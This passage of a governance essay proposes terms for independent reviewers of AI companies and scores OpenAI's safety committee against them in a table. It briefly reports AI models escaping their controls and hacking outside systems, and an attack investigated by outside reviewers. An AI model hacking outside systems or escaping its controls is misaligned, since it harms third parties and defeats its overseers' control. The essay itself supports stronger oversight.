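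A single term of about four years would free reviewers from worrying about reappointment. The company should be able to remove a reviewer early only for a stated cause, such as incompetence or a leak, and only if the body that approved the appointment agrees. The evidence for single terms is mostly theoretical and divided. In Strausz's model, the hope of future work keeps a certifier honest, but only because every false rating is discovered, which is unlikely in AI. One drawback of a single term is that reviewers would leave just as they had come to know the company well. A company might also reasonably object that four years is a long time to keep a poorly chosen reviewer.

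Part-time reviewers also need a few technical staff who answer only to them, and a budget for outside tests, or they will have to accept what managers tell them. The evidence for this comes from cases, not experiments. BP's panel had engineers among its members, while METR and Redwood had too few people to read most of the transcripts themselves. The staff and tests would probably cost a few million dollars a year, a trivial amount for a company that was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September. It is harder to answer the objection that hiring testers for a company's committee leaves fewer for the government's centre.

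### Model terms: evidence, drafts and publication

Reviewers should be able to see any record, test any model and question any employee. The company should tell them within three days if a model escapes its controls or an intruder gets in. The reviewers' report should list everything the company refused to show them. One well-documented case strongly supports this level of access. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack changed their account after OpenAI gave them more transcripts. Answering requests would take staff time, but the main concern is security, because each extra person with access is another target for thieves. The FRONTIER Act would let companies require on-site reading and forbid copying, which should reduce that risk without hiding evidence from reviewers.

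The clause on drafts is the easiest to adopt. The company may correct facts, but only in writing, and the reviewers must log every change they make in response. New York's investigation of Promontory is good evidence of what can happen without such a log, although nobody has tested these logs experimentally. Lawyers will object that the log could end up in court and make managers reluctant to comment at all. Some reluctance would be useful, because some of the comments at Standard Chartered should not have been made.

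The reviewers should control publication. They should announce each review when it starts, with its terms of reference, and publish their findings by a date fixed in advance. Otherwise a company can hide a bad verdict by never mentioning the review. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it should mark each cut and give the reason.

The case for publishing reviews rests on theory and on famous examples that may not be typical. Publishing a serious weakness before the company has fixed it could do harm, so reviewers should be able to delay publishing that part while giving the government the full text immediately. A company might also commission fewer reviews if it can't control what reviewers publish, which is the best argument for making some reviews compulsory.

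A reviewer who disagrees with the majority should be able to attach a signed dissent and take it to a named government office. This keeps a committee from presenting a divided decision as unanimous. There is little evidence that this works, and members may discuss issues less openly if they start writing for an audience. Companies will also fear that a dissenter could reveal secrets, so the same redaction rules should apply to dissents.

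Employees need a similar route to the reviewers, because committee members can't dissent over warnings they never receive. Basu recounts that on the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

### Model terms: conflicts and follow-up

Reviewers with a conflict of interest should stay out of both the discussion and the decision it affects. Former officials should also stay out of matters involving their old agency's dealings with the company. Someone else, such as the committee's secretary, should announce the conflict, which eases the pressure on colleagues to go along with the reviewer. There is good experimental evidence that disclosure alone is not enough, but little direct evidence that recusal works better. Recusal can also leave a small committee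 without the only member who understands the subject. In that case, the member could answer written questions and leave before the others decide.

The clause on later employment would bar reviewers from working for the company, or taking fees from it, for two years after they leave the review role. It would have stopped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving straight from Anthropic's Trust to an executive job at the company. The evidence from regulators and credit analysts is mixed, but the prospect of a job seems to do the most harm when a case involves a likely employer. A ban on joining only the company under review fits that pattern better than a ban on the whole industry. Good candidates may still refuse a role that bars them from one of the few places where they could do their best work. Paying them for part of the two years would cost more but make the ban easier to accept.

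Finally, the company should answer each recommendation in writing within 30 days, and someone who did not write the recommendations should later check what it did. At BP, by contrast, a member of the panel did the checking. TEPCO's repeated lapses show why a promise to reform isn't enough. There is also tentative evidence from Gujarat that auditors became more accurate after an unexpected repeat check. Follow-up takes managers' time, and they may object that a new model will replace the old one before anyone checks. Short deadlines help with that, as does checking the new model for the same fault.

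### How OpenAI's committee compares

The table applies these terms to the SSC. "Met" means that a published document grants the right, whether or not anyone has seen it used. Some of the missing terms may exist in documents that OpenAI hasn't released.

| Clause | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Unmet | The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board |
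| Pay and equity | Not public | OpenAI's announcements give no terms |
| Tenure and removal | Not public | No published rule found |
| Staff | Not public | The charity has a right to resources, but nobody outside knows whether the committee has staff |
| Access for the chair | Met | The chair receives the company board's papers and its safety information |
| Access for the whole committee | Not public | No published right to question staff or demand records |
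| Drafts | Not public | No published rule found |
| Publication | Unmet | The yearly report covers the company's mission, and the agreements don't require the committee to publish findings |
| Dissent | Not public | Christiano speaks out as a private citizen, but no rule on formal dissent is known |
| Recusal | Not public | OpenAI has not released its conflict policy |
| Later employment | Not public | No published rule found |
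| Power to require a fix | Met | The committee can order changes and halt releases |
| Checks on whether the fix worked | Not public | OpenAI has reported no orders or deadlines |

The committee has the power that most paid reviewers lack, and OpenAI could settle many of the other entries without changing how it works. Not For Private Gain has asked for the board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the contract language behind its right of approval. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give that contract to the California Attorney General, so publishing it would only show the public a document that the state is already entitled to see. OpenAI could redact technical secrets first, though a contract about approval rights probably contains few.
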